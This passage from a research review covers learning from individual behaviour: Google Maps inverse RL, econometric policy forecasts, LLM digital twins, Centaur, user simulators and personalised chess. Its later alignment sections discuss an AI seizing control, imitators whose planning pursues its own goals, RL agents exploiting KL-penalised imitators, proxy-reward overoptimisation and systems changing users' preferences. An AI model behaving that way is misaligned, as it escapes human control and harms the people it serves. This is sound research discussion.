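Kim and colleagues note that depth usually fell near vehicles in the pedestrian game and rose in the driving game, so more impulsive people seem to show a stronger version of the usual change in both. This explanation is plausible, and a new study could test it by predicting the sign for each game in advance. The driving result needs particular caution because repeated fits of the model ranked the drivers very differently on this measure, with an average correlation of only 0.20 between runs.

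Even a strong and stable link between impulsivity and planning depth would support only the model's account of how people plan, and would not show that it had correctly inferred what they want. Kim and colleagues do not claim to have found participants' true rewards. They describe the learned reward as a summary of each person within one environment and do not transfer it to another. To check the reward, they could ask participants how they weigh speed against safety, or change the points for each and see whether the model predicts how participants respond.

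### Forecasting the effect of a change

Predicting how people respond to a change is a demanding test because a model can't pass by repeating what they did before. Even a very large study may not provide this test. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes dividing trips from a two-week period by date, then training on one part and testing on the other, but the road network was the same in both.

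Google Research's *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* reports a relative improvement of 16 to 24% in how often the suggested route exactly matched the one a person took. For driving worldwide, the match rate rose from 42.8% with hand-tuned penalties to 49.6% with the learned reward. The 24% figure is for mopeds and other two-wheelers in only nine metropolitan areas.

This is still a harder test than predicting one turn at a time, since a single wrong turn makes the whole route count as a miss. The same reward also has to work for many different destinations. But a reward can pass by learning facts about particular roads, as the driving results for the nine areas suggest:

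| What the reward depends on | Routes matched exactly |
|---|---|
| Travel time and hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% |
| Features of the road, combined by a neural network | 46.3% |
| The same features, plus a separate number for every road segment | 50.3% |

More than half of the improvement came from the separate adjustments learned for individual road segments. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed. The model learned a large positive adjustment for that segment, which cancelled the error. This improved the suggested route, but it is not evidence that drivers prefer gated roads. A newly built road would have no trips from which to learn an adjustment.

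The trips also came from people navigating with the app, so some of them were probably following its suggestions instead of their own preferences. When the engineers used a reward learned in one region to predict routes in another, accuracy fell. They attribute this to local preferences, but differences in roads or map errors could contribute. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) review similar studies in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* and conclude that there is still little evidence from actual interventions or from transfer between road networks. They warn that a reward that reproduces current routes may not predict the effects of a toll or a closed road.

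Economists have more experience with such forecasts. In *structural econometrics*, researchers estimate people's preferences from their choices and use them to predict the effects of new policies. Rawat and Rust describe a model of the Danish car market, estimated while the tax on new cars was very high. It predicts that lowering this tax and raising the tax on fuel would make most citizens better off, increase revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. Rawat and Rust compare such simulations to crash tests, but only actually changing the taxes would show whether this forecast was right.

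Sometimes the change does happen, and the forecast can be checked against it. *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model* (Todd and Wolpin, 2003) discusses a study by Lumsdaine, Stock and Wise of a firm that in 1982 offered older workers a bonus to retire. Using only earlier data, a model of workers' preferences forecast the resulting departures better than a statistical model without preferences. In another study, of young men's careers, a model of this type forecast white-collar employment better than a statistical model did, but blue-collar employment worse. A version that assumed the men gave no thought to the future made forecasts that were not credible, which is evidence against that assumption about how they planned.

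Todd and Wolpin had a stronger test because the change they studied came from a randomised experiment. In 1997, Mexico began a programme called PROGRESA, which paid poor families if their children attended school regularly. Evaluators randomly assigned 320 rural villages to the programme and 186 to a control group. The payments averaged 55 US dollars a month, about a quarter of family income, and were mostly for schooling.

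The researchers estimated their model on data from the control villages and from the other villages before payments began, so no family had yet received a subsidy. In the model, couples decide over the years whether to have another child and whether each child goes to school, works or stays at home. They care about their children's schooling, their own time at home and what the household can buy.

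Differences in children's wages made the forecast possible. If a child can earn 100 pesos a week, going to school costs the family 100 pesos. A subsidy of 60 pesos reduces that cost to 40. The family then faces the same trade-off as one whose child can earn only 40, but it has 60 pesos more to spend. Todd and Wolpin could therefore use the way attendance varied with wages and income to estimate how families would respond to a payment they had never been offered.

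The forecast depended on assuming that parents treat a peso from the subsidy like a peso earned by a child. Another group of economists relaxed this assumption, but used data from families already receiving the subsidy. Todd and Wolpin also assumed that control families did not expect to join the programme later. The model fitted these families' behaviour about as well in 1998 as in 1997, before the programme started. It should have fitted worse in 1998 if the families had expected to join.

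The predicted effects closely matched those measured in the experiment. Because the villages were assigned at random, the difference between the groups reliably measured the subsidy's effect. The match therefore supports the estimated preferences much more strongly than a good fit to existing behaviour would. The comparison also appears in the published version, *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (Wolpin and Todd, 2006). Todd and Wolpin then used the model to design a payment schedule that should increase schooling more at a similar cost, although the experiment did not test that schedule.

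The experiment compared groups of families, so a good forecast does not show that the model was right about any particular family. Nor does it show why parents valued schooling, since the model only gives them a benefit from having a child in school. One parent may value education for its own sake, and another may hope the child will earn more as an adult. Both could respond to the subsidy in the same way, but if wages for educated workers fell, only the second would have a reason to take the child out of school.

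## Language models that imitate particular people

A *digital twin* is a language model given data about a real person to answer as that person would. Researchers hope that twins can replace some survey respondents, and Simile, a start-up based on one of the first twin studies, has raised $100 million. In one respect, twins are easier to test than chess models, because a researcher can ask the twin and the person a new question and compare their answers.

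### Making a twin

The usual method is to put the person's data into the *prompt*, the text a language model receives before it replies, without changing the model's parameters. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) describes the two best-known examples. Park and colleagues (2024) made digital twins of more than 1,000 people from transcripts of two-hour interviews. Toubia and colleagues (2025) released Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of about 2,000 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions on their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. One person's answers take up about 128,000 characters of the prompt, and the new question follows them.

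Another method is to fine-tune a model on texts the person has written, but few people have enough samples, and keeping a separate model for everyone is expensive. Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, give these reasons for using prompts instead. They gave models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 five samples of a person's writing and a summary of another text by the same person, then asked for a new version of that text in the person's style. They judged the results with classifiers trained on the writing of about 400 authors. The models imitated news articles and emails fairly well but did worse on blogs and forum posts, and extra samples helped little. Because the summary supplied the content, even a perfect score would show only that a model could write like the person, not that it could predict what the person would want to say.

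### An encouraging start and a larger test

People don't always answer the same question the same way twice, so Park and colleagues divided their twins' accuracy by the accuracy with which people reproduced their own earlier answers. The result was 85% on the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. The twins in Twin-2K-500 were 72% accurate, which was 88% of people's own consistency.

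Peng and colleagues were not satisfied with this evidence. Park and colleagues had not published their data, so outsiders could not check how closely the interviews overlapped with the test questions. Both studies also relied on well-known surveys and experiments, which the language models' training data might have covered. Nobody had compared the Twin-2K-500 twins with models given only a person's demographics.

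To fill these gaps, Peng and colleagues invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to sharing misinformation. Between April and June 2025, 1,784 of them took part. The twins ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. For each of 164 outcomes, the researchers calculated

accuracy = 1 − (average distance between the person's answer and the twin's) / (range of the scale).

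They also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins', which is 1 if the two sets of answers rise and fall exactly in line with each other and 0 if there is no such relationship.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
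| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The full twins were not significantly more accurate than models given only demographics. A model that knew nothing about the person achieved 98% of the full twins' accuracy, so twins can come close to people's own consistency while making little use of personal data. (The correlation for this model is above zero because some participants saw different versions of a question.)

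### Why accuracy and correlation disagree

Suppose two people with similar demographics rate how little control they feel they have, on a scale from 1 to 7. One answers 2 and the other 4. A model given only their demographics predicts 3 for both, while their full twins predict 3 and 5. Every prediction is off by one point, so both methods have an accuracy of 1 − 1/6 = 0.83. But only the full twins' predictions correctly show who feels less in control.

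Peng and colleagues use this example to explain a real result. On one measure of lack of control, adding the full data raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907. A model can achieve high accuracy by predicting the usual answer for everyone, because most people's answers are close to it. Under correlation, a model that gives everyone the same answer gets no credit. Correlation also doesn't capture errors that affect everyone equally, so a twin with a high correlation may still give the wrong answer on the person's behalf.

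The full twins' answers were less spread out than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. A twin also resembled a typical member of the person's demographic group more closely than it resembled the person. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' answers differed on average by 0.252 from the person's, by 0.175 from those of the model with no personal data, and by 0.132 from those of the demographic model.

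Some ways of calculating correlation can hide this problem. Park and colleagues reported a much higher figure, but they correlated each person's answers with the twin's across questions. If nearly everyone rates honesty highly and queueing poorly, a twin that gives the average answer to each question will correlate well with almost anyone. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, calculated correlations both across questions for each person and across people on Twin-2K-500. The correlations across questions were medium to large, but most of those across people were below 0.30, and on about half of the tasks they were no better than random answers would produce.

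Twins can reproduce the result of an experiment without capturing anything about the individuals in it. Shuffling the twins' answers among the people in each condition would leave every average unchanged. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, September 2026) reanalysed 12 experiments from Twin-2K-500. One tested *framing*, the tendency to choose differently when the same outcomes are described as gains or as losses. The effect was similar in people (0.76 standard deviations) and their twins (0.94), but the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers within each condition was 0.003. The median correlation across the 12 experiments was 0.028.

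A weak correlation also limits how many respondents twins can replace. When researchers combine twins' answers with real ones to estimate an average, a correlation of ρ between them improves precision by at most as much as multiplying the number of real respondents by 1/(1 − ρ²). At ρ = 0.2, a survey of 1,000 people with unlimited twins would be about as precise as a survey of 1,040 people without them.

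A person's old answers may be a poor guide to their answer to a new question, so these figures should not be judged against a perfect correlation of 1. Peng and colleagues checked this by training a conventional prediction program on the same personal data and other participants' real answers to the new question. The program's correlation stayed below 0.29 even with data from 650 participants. The twins, which were given no answers to the new question, did as well as the program did when it had data from about 180 participants. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from the data, although the twins' tendency towards typical answers makes it worse.

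### Newer models

Peng and colleagues repeated their tests with GPT-5, DeepSeek, several Gemini models including Gemini 3 Pro, and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on Twin-2K-500. GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off still gave the best results, with a correlation of only 0.232. Zhang and Ma tried later models, including DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma 4, on the original Twin-2K-500 tasks. Accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%, so no model clearly improved on the first twins' 71.7%. Wang and colleagues included GPT-5.4 in a test about political attitudes and found that newer models improved some measures but did not reliably reduce the number of people a study needs. Stronger models have appeared since, but these results give little reason to expect a better general model to automatically make a better twin.

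More capable models can be worse at reproducing people's mistakes. In a test of *anchoring*, people's estimates of the number of African countries move towards a number they have just seen, but Qwen 2.5 Max gave the correct answer, 54, for 99.95% of the twins. The personalised chess networks predicted blunders better than general ones did, whereas the language-model twins often gave the right answer when the person had made a mistake.

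When twins reproduce a human bias, they may be repeating published findings about it from the model's training data. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the twins strongly tended to stick with the default option in a famous experiment, but not in a new experiment that tested the same bias.

Zhang and Ma found that digital twins predicted a person's answers to personality questions almost as well from a selection of closely related answers as from the full set, and much less well from demographics. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (November 2026) reported that when models estimated personality traits from people's writing, most stayed close to the population average or to their own default, whoever the person was. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only for some traits.

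### Centaur and the dispute over prediction

Peng and colleagues also built twins on Centaur, a language model designed to predict human behaviour, but these did worse than the twins built on GPT. Binz and colleagues (2025) made Centaur by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, on written transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, which contain more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. Centaur learned to predict each choice from the instructions and everything that had happened so far in the experiment, which amounts to behavioural cloning.

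Binz and colleagues base their case for Centaur on its breadth. Most models in psychology cover a single task, but a theory of the mind should cover all of them. They therefore consider a model that can predict behaviour in any domain an important step. Centaur outperformed the models that psychologists had designed for individual tasks. It also predicted people and experiments that were not in its training data, and fine-tuning brought its internal activity closer to recordings of human brain activity. A shortcut that works in one experiment would probably fail in many others, so predicting behaviour across many experiments is more impressive than a high score on a single task.

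Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, reply that a theory of cognition has to propose mechanisms, which Centaur does not do. They see it as a move towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. They also argue that a good theory rules out some patterns of behaviour. No serious theory of memory allows people to remember long lists better than short ones, or to recall events more easily as time passes. Centaur could learn either pattern if it appeared in the data, so its success does little to explain why people behave as they do.

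Their complaint about Centaur's size is weaker. They calculate that it has about 7,000 parameters for every choice in its training data, which suggests that it could memorise those choices. But fine-tuning adjusted only a small set of added parameters and left Llama's own unchanged. Memorising the training data also would not explain good predictions for new participants.

In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models without Centaur's special training could match its results. In the *two-step task*, a person's first choice affects which options come next. Models that had received a description of this task but no training on it predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. Models without the special training also matched brain recordings to a similar degree.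 Da Pelo and colleagues call it an *ascription fallacy* to conclude from similar behaviour that two systems work in the same way.

This result undermines the claim that a good fit is evidence of human-like mechanisms. Centaur may still have them, since several models could have learned similar mechanisms from the same kinds of text. Determining whether it does would require experiments on the network's internals, like those on the maze and Sokoban agents.

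Changing the instructions tests more directly whether Centaur represents what people are trying to do. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026), another critique, explains that at each step Centaur receives the opening text, which includes the instructions, followed by every outcome so far. Centaur could therefore predict well by understanding the instructions or by continuing the pattern of earlier choices.

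Suppose participants in an experiment with four slot machines are told to win as many points as possible. To test whether a model uses this goal, a researcher could change the instructions to ask for as few points as possible. A model that uses the goal should then start choosing the worst machine, while one that has learned how people usually play will go on choosing the best. The model has to make its own choices from the first round, because if the prompt contained a real person's choices under the old instructions, even a model that understood the new ones could reasonably continue the old pattern.

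The researcher would also need to give people the altered instructions, because some will misread them or slip back into trying to win. Orr and colleagues point out that even the unaltered comparison lacks this control. Many of the original experiments used pictures and timed responses, while Centaur reads a written description. Binz and colleagues did not give the written versions to people, so nobody knows whether people would make the same choices when reading them.

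### Training on inferred beliefs and goals

In *HUMANLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) train *user simulators*, models that write what a particular user would write, to capture the thinking behind a user's words. They argue that a model trained to reproduce a person's exact words mainly learns habits such as frequent emojis and can miss the person's opinion. In their main example, a user criticises a policy sarcastically, and the imitating model produces the emojis without the user's main points.

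HumanLM learns to describe the user's state of mind before it writes a reply. The descriptions cover the user's beliefs, goals, values, emotions, stance and manner of communicating. A second language model reads the user's real reply and scores how well each description fits it, and reinforcement learning makes descriptions with high scores more likely. Training also rewards HumanLM's replies when they express the same things as the real ones.

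Wu and colleagues tested it on comments, reviews, emails and other texts by 26,000 people. A different language model compared each generated reply with the real one.

| Training | Average score, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None (Qwen3-8b, the starting model) | 9.5 |
| Imitating users' exact replies | 6.5 |
| Imitating replies along with invented thoughts | 8.6 |
| Reward for matching the content of replies | 10.3 |
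| HumanLM | 13.2 |

HumanLM beat the best alternative on each of the six datasets, by a relative average of 16.3%, though all of the scores were low. Imitation training made the starting model worse, which supports Wu and colleagues' criticism. But the test measured much the same thing that HumanLM was rewarded for in training, and the imitating model was not trained for it. HumanLM also beat the model rewarded for matching the content of replies, which is a fairer comparison and suggests that describing states of mind helps.

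In a further study, 111 people each wrote a reply to a Reddit post, then rated three simulated replies for similarity to their own. They rated HumanLM's reply the most similar 41.4% of the time, compared with 30.6% and 27.9% for the other two models, a statistically significant difference. However, neither of the other models had been trained to imitate exact replies, so the study did not test the claim about emojis. The models also received a profile of each participant's values and communication style, based on questions the participant had just answered, so they did not have to infer these from behaviour.

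A more basic problem is that nobody asked the users what they had been thinking. The scoring model scored each description by how well it fit the user's text. Suppose a shop owner opposes a new cycle lane because he fears losing customers, but his comment mentions only the danger to pedestrians. "Cares about pedestrians" would score high and "fears losing customers" would score low. HumanLM would therefore learn the reasons a language model infers from a comment, which may not be the person's own.

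### Asking people what they were thinking

For *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 1,058 people to use a chatbot for tasks of their own choosing and to note privately why they sent each message and what they thought of each reply. In one conversation, a user asks for help preparing for a trip. The user's notes show that they are an anxious, inexperienced traveller and that they find the chatbot's checklist too generic because it ignores the conference they are going to. Their next message only asks for a more structured breakdown.

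Three leading models of early 2026, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then tried to infer these thoughts from the conversations. A language model rated how similar their guesses were to the users' notes on a scale from 1 to 5, where 2 means minimal overlap and 3 means partial overlap. The average was 2.93 for users' reasons and 2.54 for their reactions, even though the models could usually see the user's next message when guessing a reaction. Several different thoughts could explain the same message, just as several rewards can explain the same walk through the park.

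Reading the notes also improved the models' predictions of the user's next message, from 21.6 to 30.6 out of 100. The notes revealed about 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction, compared with 450 in the messages from the same conversations. A simulator could therefore reproduce every message and still miss more than half of these cases.

People's own reports of their thoughts are an imperfect standard. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that having to write down thoughts may change them, and that people can report only what they are aware of. Still, a report comes from the person and can contradict what a model infers from their words.

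Adding a model's guesses about a user's thoughts does not always improve on imitation. For *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro write the thoughts and ratings that might lie behind users' messages, then trained simulators to produce these along with the messages. These simulators were usually better at predicting users' wording than simulators trained on the messages alone. But at all three model sizes, they were slightly worse at criticising the chatbot when the real user had done so. The largest model scored 69.9 on this with the generated thoughts and 73.8 without them. Wu and colleagues used a different measure, so the studies do not directly conflict, but this result shows that plain imitation can capture more than surface habits.

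### Simulated users and real ones

Companies increasingly use simulated users to train and test AI agents, so errors in the simulation can affect products. In October 2026, Phan, Huynh and colleagues reported in *MIMESIS* that one agent, based on GPT-5.5, completed its tasks 63.6% of the time with real people and 82.4% to 84.4% of the time when leading language models played the user. Those models are trained to be helpful, so they explain what they want clearly and cooperate, while real users leave things out and lose patience.

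Simulators trained specifically to imitate users came within 10.3 percentage points of the real success rate. Phan and colleagues trained their own simulator partly on the thoughts that users had reported in ThoughtTrace. But success rates are averages, so they could match even if simulated users were difficult for different reasons than real users.

Language models acting as judges can also misjudge what real people want. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) built a research assistant that reads papers a scientist has chosen, writes a profile of the scientist's interests, and uses it to tailor reports. The assistant did well on tests with simulated users and a language model as the judge. Then 21 computer science researchers tried it in 90-minute interviews. They were satisfied with 73% of what it produced, but they complained about nine common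 kinds of error that had not shown up in the earlier tests. Some profiles exaggerated a researcher's expertise, and others contrasted the researcher with a position they held.

Balepur and colleagues then checked whether language models could have found these errors. They gave four models a definition of each error, six examples, and the same information the users had seen. Users had liked two-thirds of the test items, so a model could score about 67% by always answering "satisfied". None of the four did significantly better than that. Better prompts or special training might help, and 21 computer scientists using one tool are a narrow sample. But the study checked the models' guesses against answers the users had already given, which makes it a stronger test than asking one language model to grade another.

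Even those answers needed interpretation. One participant avoided the assistant's more complex suggestions until they felt it understood the basics. This choice reflected what the participant thought the assistant could do, as well as what they wanted from it. A model that learned only from the suggestions this participant accepted might have inferred a preference for simple tasks.

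## When to reproduce a style and when to infer values

Suppose a chess player wants to build three programs from her recorded games. The first is a sparring partner that plays as she does, for a teammate to practise against. The second is a coach. The third is an agent that, with her opponents' agreement, takes over her correspondence games, in which each side has days to make a move, while she is on holiday. In her recorded games, she repeatedly makes an oversight that loses a knight, and she favours an opening that is slightly weaker than the alternatives.

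| Use | The lost knight | The weaker opening | Who decides what counts as an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparring partner | Lose it as often as she does | Play it as often as she does | Nobody has to |
| Coach | Foresee it and train her to avoid it | Tell her what it costs | An engine measures the cost, and she decides what to work on |
| Agent acting for her | Keep the knight, unless she would give it up on purpose | Play it, if she likes it | She does |

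A sparring partner that kept the knight would prepare the teammate for a different opponent. Measures of similarity, such as move-matching accuracy, are the right tests for this use, and it does not matter whether the program represents her goal. Frisoni and colleagues note that people already train against chess programs, and that commercial bots from Play Magnus and Chess.com imitate particular players using undisclosed methods.

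Coaching a chess player requires a model of her play that can predict her mistakes, which is why Tang and colleagues call a model of individual style a prerequisite for tailored instruction. It also requires a standard of good play, which a model of her style does not contain. A chess engine can supply one because the rules of chess determine who has won, but the engine's best move may be a poor lesson for a player who could never have found it. *Discovering High-Quality Chess Puzzles with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an attempt to choose puzzles that help a player learn, and notes that few projects have used the knowledge in strong chess programs to teach people.

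The agent's task is the hardest, because the rules of chess do not determine what she wants from a game. She would probably want it to keep the knight. But if she gives up pieces on purpose when she plays a grandchild, an agent that played to win would spoil the game. Some of the moves that an engine flags for lowering her chance of winning may therefore be deliberate, and only she can tell which were mistakes.

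### The case for imitation

An imitator does not maximise a reward, so there is no risk of giving it the wrong one. If it imitates well, it also behaves much as people do. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, apply this reasoning to the risk that an advanced AI system might take control of the world and cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and caused extinction would therefore be imitating people very badly, which an advanced imitator should not do. Cohen and Hutter do consider some other types of AI dangerous.

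Cohen and Hutter answer six objections, two of which concern the difference between copying behaviour and pursuing a goal. In one of these, David Krueger argues that "achieve X in the best possible way" is a simpler description than "achieve X as a human would". A learner that favours simple explanations might settle on the first, which could include seizing resources to make sure of X. Cohen and Hutter reply that even very careful human work is easy to tell apart from such behaviour. They add that a model has to fit the whole dataset, and that it is complicated to describe people as acting like people except in a few contexts where they act optimally.

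Chess gives this reply some support, since the personalised Maia networks learned their players' blunders instead of drifting towards perfect play. By contrast, the digital twins that gave the correct number of African countries were general-purpose models with a person's data in the prompt, and nobody had trained them on people's answers to that question.

The other objection, from Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that a program that predicts people's plans must be able to plan, and its planning part might pursue its own goals. Cohen and Hutter answer that a program can compute a plan without carrying it out. An imitator might work out a whole attack to predict a player's next move, but it uses the result only to make that prediction. They add that predicting people requires only the somewhat lazy planning that people do.

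Both replies rely on the imitator being accurate, and an imitator is least likely to be accurate in situations that its demonstrator never faced. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed one that asks for help when it is unsure. It keeps a set of models that could plausibly describe the demonstrator, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. Suppose two models of a walker remain plausible:

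| | Park | Main road | Ask her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.1 | – |
| Model B | 0.6 | 0.4 | – |
| The imitator | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The lowest probabilities add up to 0.7, and with the remaining probability of 0.3 the imitator asks the demonstrator what to do. As her answers rule out one of the models, the two rows converge and the questions become rare. In a simulation, the imitator chose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency, who would leave if the choices clearly stopped matching their tastes. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,000 of which called for a recommendation, it asked the demonstrator about 487 times on average. No client left in any of the 20 runs.

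Cohen and colleagues prove that if an event would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, it is also unlikely with the imitator in charge. The guarantee is loose because the upper limit on the event's probability under the imitator falls much more slowly than its probability under the demonstrator. It also requires the true demonstrator to be among the models considered, which the researchers concede is unrealistic in many settings.

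### Adding a reward to an imitator

Developers often want something better than an imitation, so they train an imitator further on a reward and penalise it for moving too far from its original behaviour. Companies commonly train language models this way. The penalty is usually the KL divergence of the new policy from the imitator's. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* why this may not keep the agent close to the person. Suppose that in a new situation the imitator gives a 1% probability to an action the person would never take, because it has no data to rule it out. With natural logarithms, an agent that always takes this action has a divergence of log(1/0.01) = 4.6 from the imitator, which a generous limit would allow. But its divergence from the person is infinite, because the person never takes the action.

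Collecting more recordings helps surprisingly little. For every model that fits the person's record, another predicts the same behaviour until some unprecedented event and reward-maximising behaviour after it. The second model fits the record equally well and takes only a slightly longer program to describe, so an open-minded imitator has to give it some weight. An agent trained on the reward can exploit that weight as soon as such an event occurs. Cohen and colleagues prove that the divergence from the imitator this requires has an upper bound that does not depend directly on the amount of training data. More data makes simple unprecedented events rarer, but extremely slowly.

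The theorem concerns an idealised imitator with unlimited computing power. To see whether anything similar happens in practice, the researchers trained a language model, Mixtral, on a reward while penalising its distance from the original model. The original tends not to rule out simple behaviour, and the trained agent exploited this, with results the researchers describe as bad but not catastrophic. They propose measuring the distance instead from an imitator that asks for help, which gives no probability to an action that any plausible model of the person rules out. Nobody can yet test this fully because the ideal version requires too much computation.

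### Copied mistakes and unequal abilities

An agent that copies what people do also copies what they do badly, as the Drivatars that crashed into other cars did. In *Against mimicry*, an essay on the website Arbital, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano accepts that an agent that never did anything its user wouldn't do would avoid most catastrophes. But he raises a less obvious problem, which is that a machine usually cannot do exactly what a person does, and the closest match may be useless.

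In the essay's example, a person stacks blocks in about three seconds on 95% of attempts and knocks the pile over on the rest. A robot can knock the pile over just as the person does, but it needs ten seconds to stack the blocks. The person would want the robot to stack them slowly, but because the person never does this, a robot that always stacks slowly never matches the person's behaviour. A robot that always knocks the pile over matches it on 5% of attempts. Failing every time is therefore the best imitation, whether the robot is scored on how often it matches the person or on how hard it is to tell the two apart.

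In practice too, an agent can behave much like a person and still fail at the task, as the simulated hand did when it hammered with very humanlike movements but never drove in the nail. A chess program can make any move that a person can, but it may not be able to follow the move up. Suppose the player on holiday often sacrifices a piece for an attack and then calculates the attack accurately. A network that copies the sacrifice but cannot calculate the attack will lose games that she would have won. Her agent would do better to play a quiet move that she rarely plays.

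Machines can also be more capable than the person they imitate. Christiano suggests imitating a person who has help from another AI system, so that the demonstrations are better than the person could give alone. This would not help the slow robot. Christiano's most obvious response there is to go back to maximising a quantity, which could be an inferred reward for stacked blocks or a human rater's score for how well the robot's actions reproduce what the demonstrator intended.

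### The case for inferring what someone wants

An agent that knows the goal is to stack the blocks can take ten seconds where the person takes three. It can also stack them on a table it has never seen, and if it later becomes faster than the person, it doesn't have to slow down to match them. A policy that only predicts the person isn't optimized to outperform them. In the correspondence chess example, inferring that the person wants to win would be enough for the agent to save the knight.

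To improve on someone, an agent has to know which parts of their behaviour to change. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Christiano imagines having unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants, and Christiano considers even this problem wide open. More data on the person's behaviour couldn't help, since the table is already complete, and predicting that behaviour perfectly would only let the agent imitate it.

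To go beyond imitation, the agent needs a model of the person's mistakes, which determines which behaviour it should discard and which it should keep. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that incompatible divisions of behaviour into goals and mistakes can predict equally well, so researchers cannot choose this model by testing how well it predicts. Christiano doubts that describing all human imperfections would be any easier than describing human behaviour completely. A principled answer to what the brain optimises might be reproductive success, which is not what people want an assistant to pursue for them.

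Christiano makes an exception for narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another as opposed to designing a city, in which people behave roughly rationally and a simple model of their errors is about right. A single chess game between two people who are both trying to win also fits this exception. It is less clear whether the exception covers deciding which games to play or whether to offer a tired friend a draw.

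Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest a partial answer called *resource rationality*, which assumes that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. On this view, habit saves people the effort of planning, and a decision made after long thought is better evidence of what someone wants than a hurried one. Researchers can apply this to chess because game records show how long each move took. A knight lost with four seconds left would be weak evidence of what the player wanted, much weaker than one given up after ten minutes' thought. The assumption narrows the range of possible errors without requiring a complete list of human biases, but people's moves alone cannot confirm it.

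A wrongly inferred goal also does more damage the harder an agent pursues it. The agent might conclude that the player wants a high rating, because she nearly always tries to win. If it is also allowed to choose her opponents, it could turn down her friends, avoid anyone who might beat her and stop playing once her rating peaks. Cohen and colleagues cite a proof that, when resources are limited, maximising a score that omits some of what matters can be arbitrarily bad for whatever it omits. They also describe experiments by Gao and colleagues, who trained agents on a simple proxy for a known reward. As training moved the agents further from their original behaviour, the true reward rose and then fell, roughly following an upside-down parabola.

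### When one person wants two things

Both approaches become harder to defend if the person's choices do not come from one consistent set of preferences. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest wants more, but the guest may be hoping the host will take the bowl away.

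Their model concerns online platforms. It divides a user into an impulsive self, which reacts to the latest item, and a reflective self, which thinks ahead. After each item, the reflective self still wants another with probability q. While it does, each item is worth v on average, and the time would be worth W if spent elsewhere. Each item also has a probability p of appealing to the impulsive self, which then goes straight on to the next one whether or not the reflective self has had enough. On average,

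items per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The last term in each formula describes the items the user consumes after the reflective self wants to stop. If the net benefit would be negative, the reflective self stays away from the platform.

The same formulas can describe someone who sits down to play a few quick games of chess online. In the table below, each game is worth 2 and the time it takes is worth 1.

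| Version of the site | q | p | Games per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More satisfying | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Slightly compulsive | 0.8 | 1/2 | 6 | 4 |
| Very compulsive | 0.8 | 3/4 | 8 | 2 |
| As compulsive as she will tolerate | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |

A site that measures only games per session cannot distinguish a more satisfying version of its game from the most compulsive one. If its designers can change only how compulsive the game is, the version that maximises playing time leaves the player no better off than if she had stayed away. If it were any more compulsive, she would quit abruptly. Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately assume that the platform wants to make its users happy, so the harm comes entirely from treating what users do as what they want.

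An imitator of this player would start another game at two in the morning. A method that assumed Boltzmann choice would infer that she valued the late games, and it might try to give her more of them. Her decision to leave the site would be informative, but it might come only after months of misleading data.

Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's actual ones. This assumption is reasonable for someone who regrets staying up, but it decides in advance which behaviour is an error. It could be wrong for a cautious person who acts on impulse some evenings and is later glad of it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes a more general problem. Preferences exist at several levels and over different periods, and it is unclear which level should have authority. They also form partly through interaction with the system meant to satisfy them, so a system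 could score well by changing what people want.

### Acting by the standards of a role

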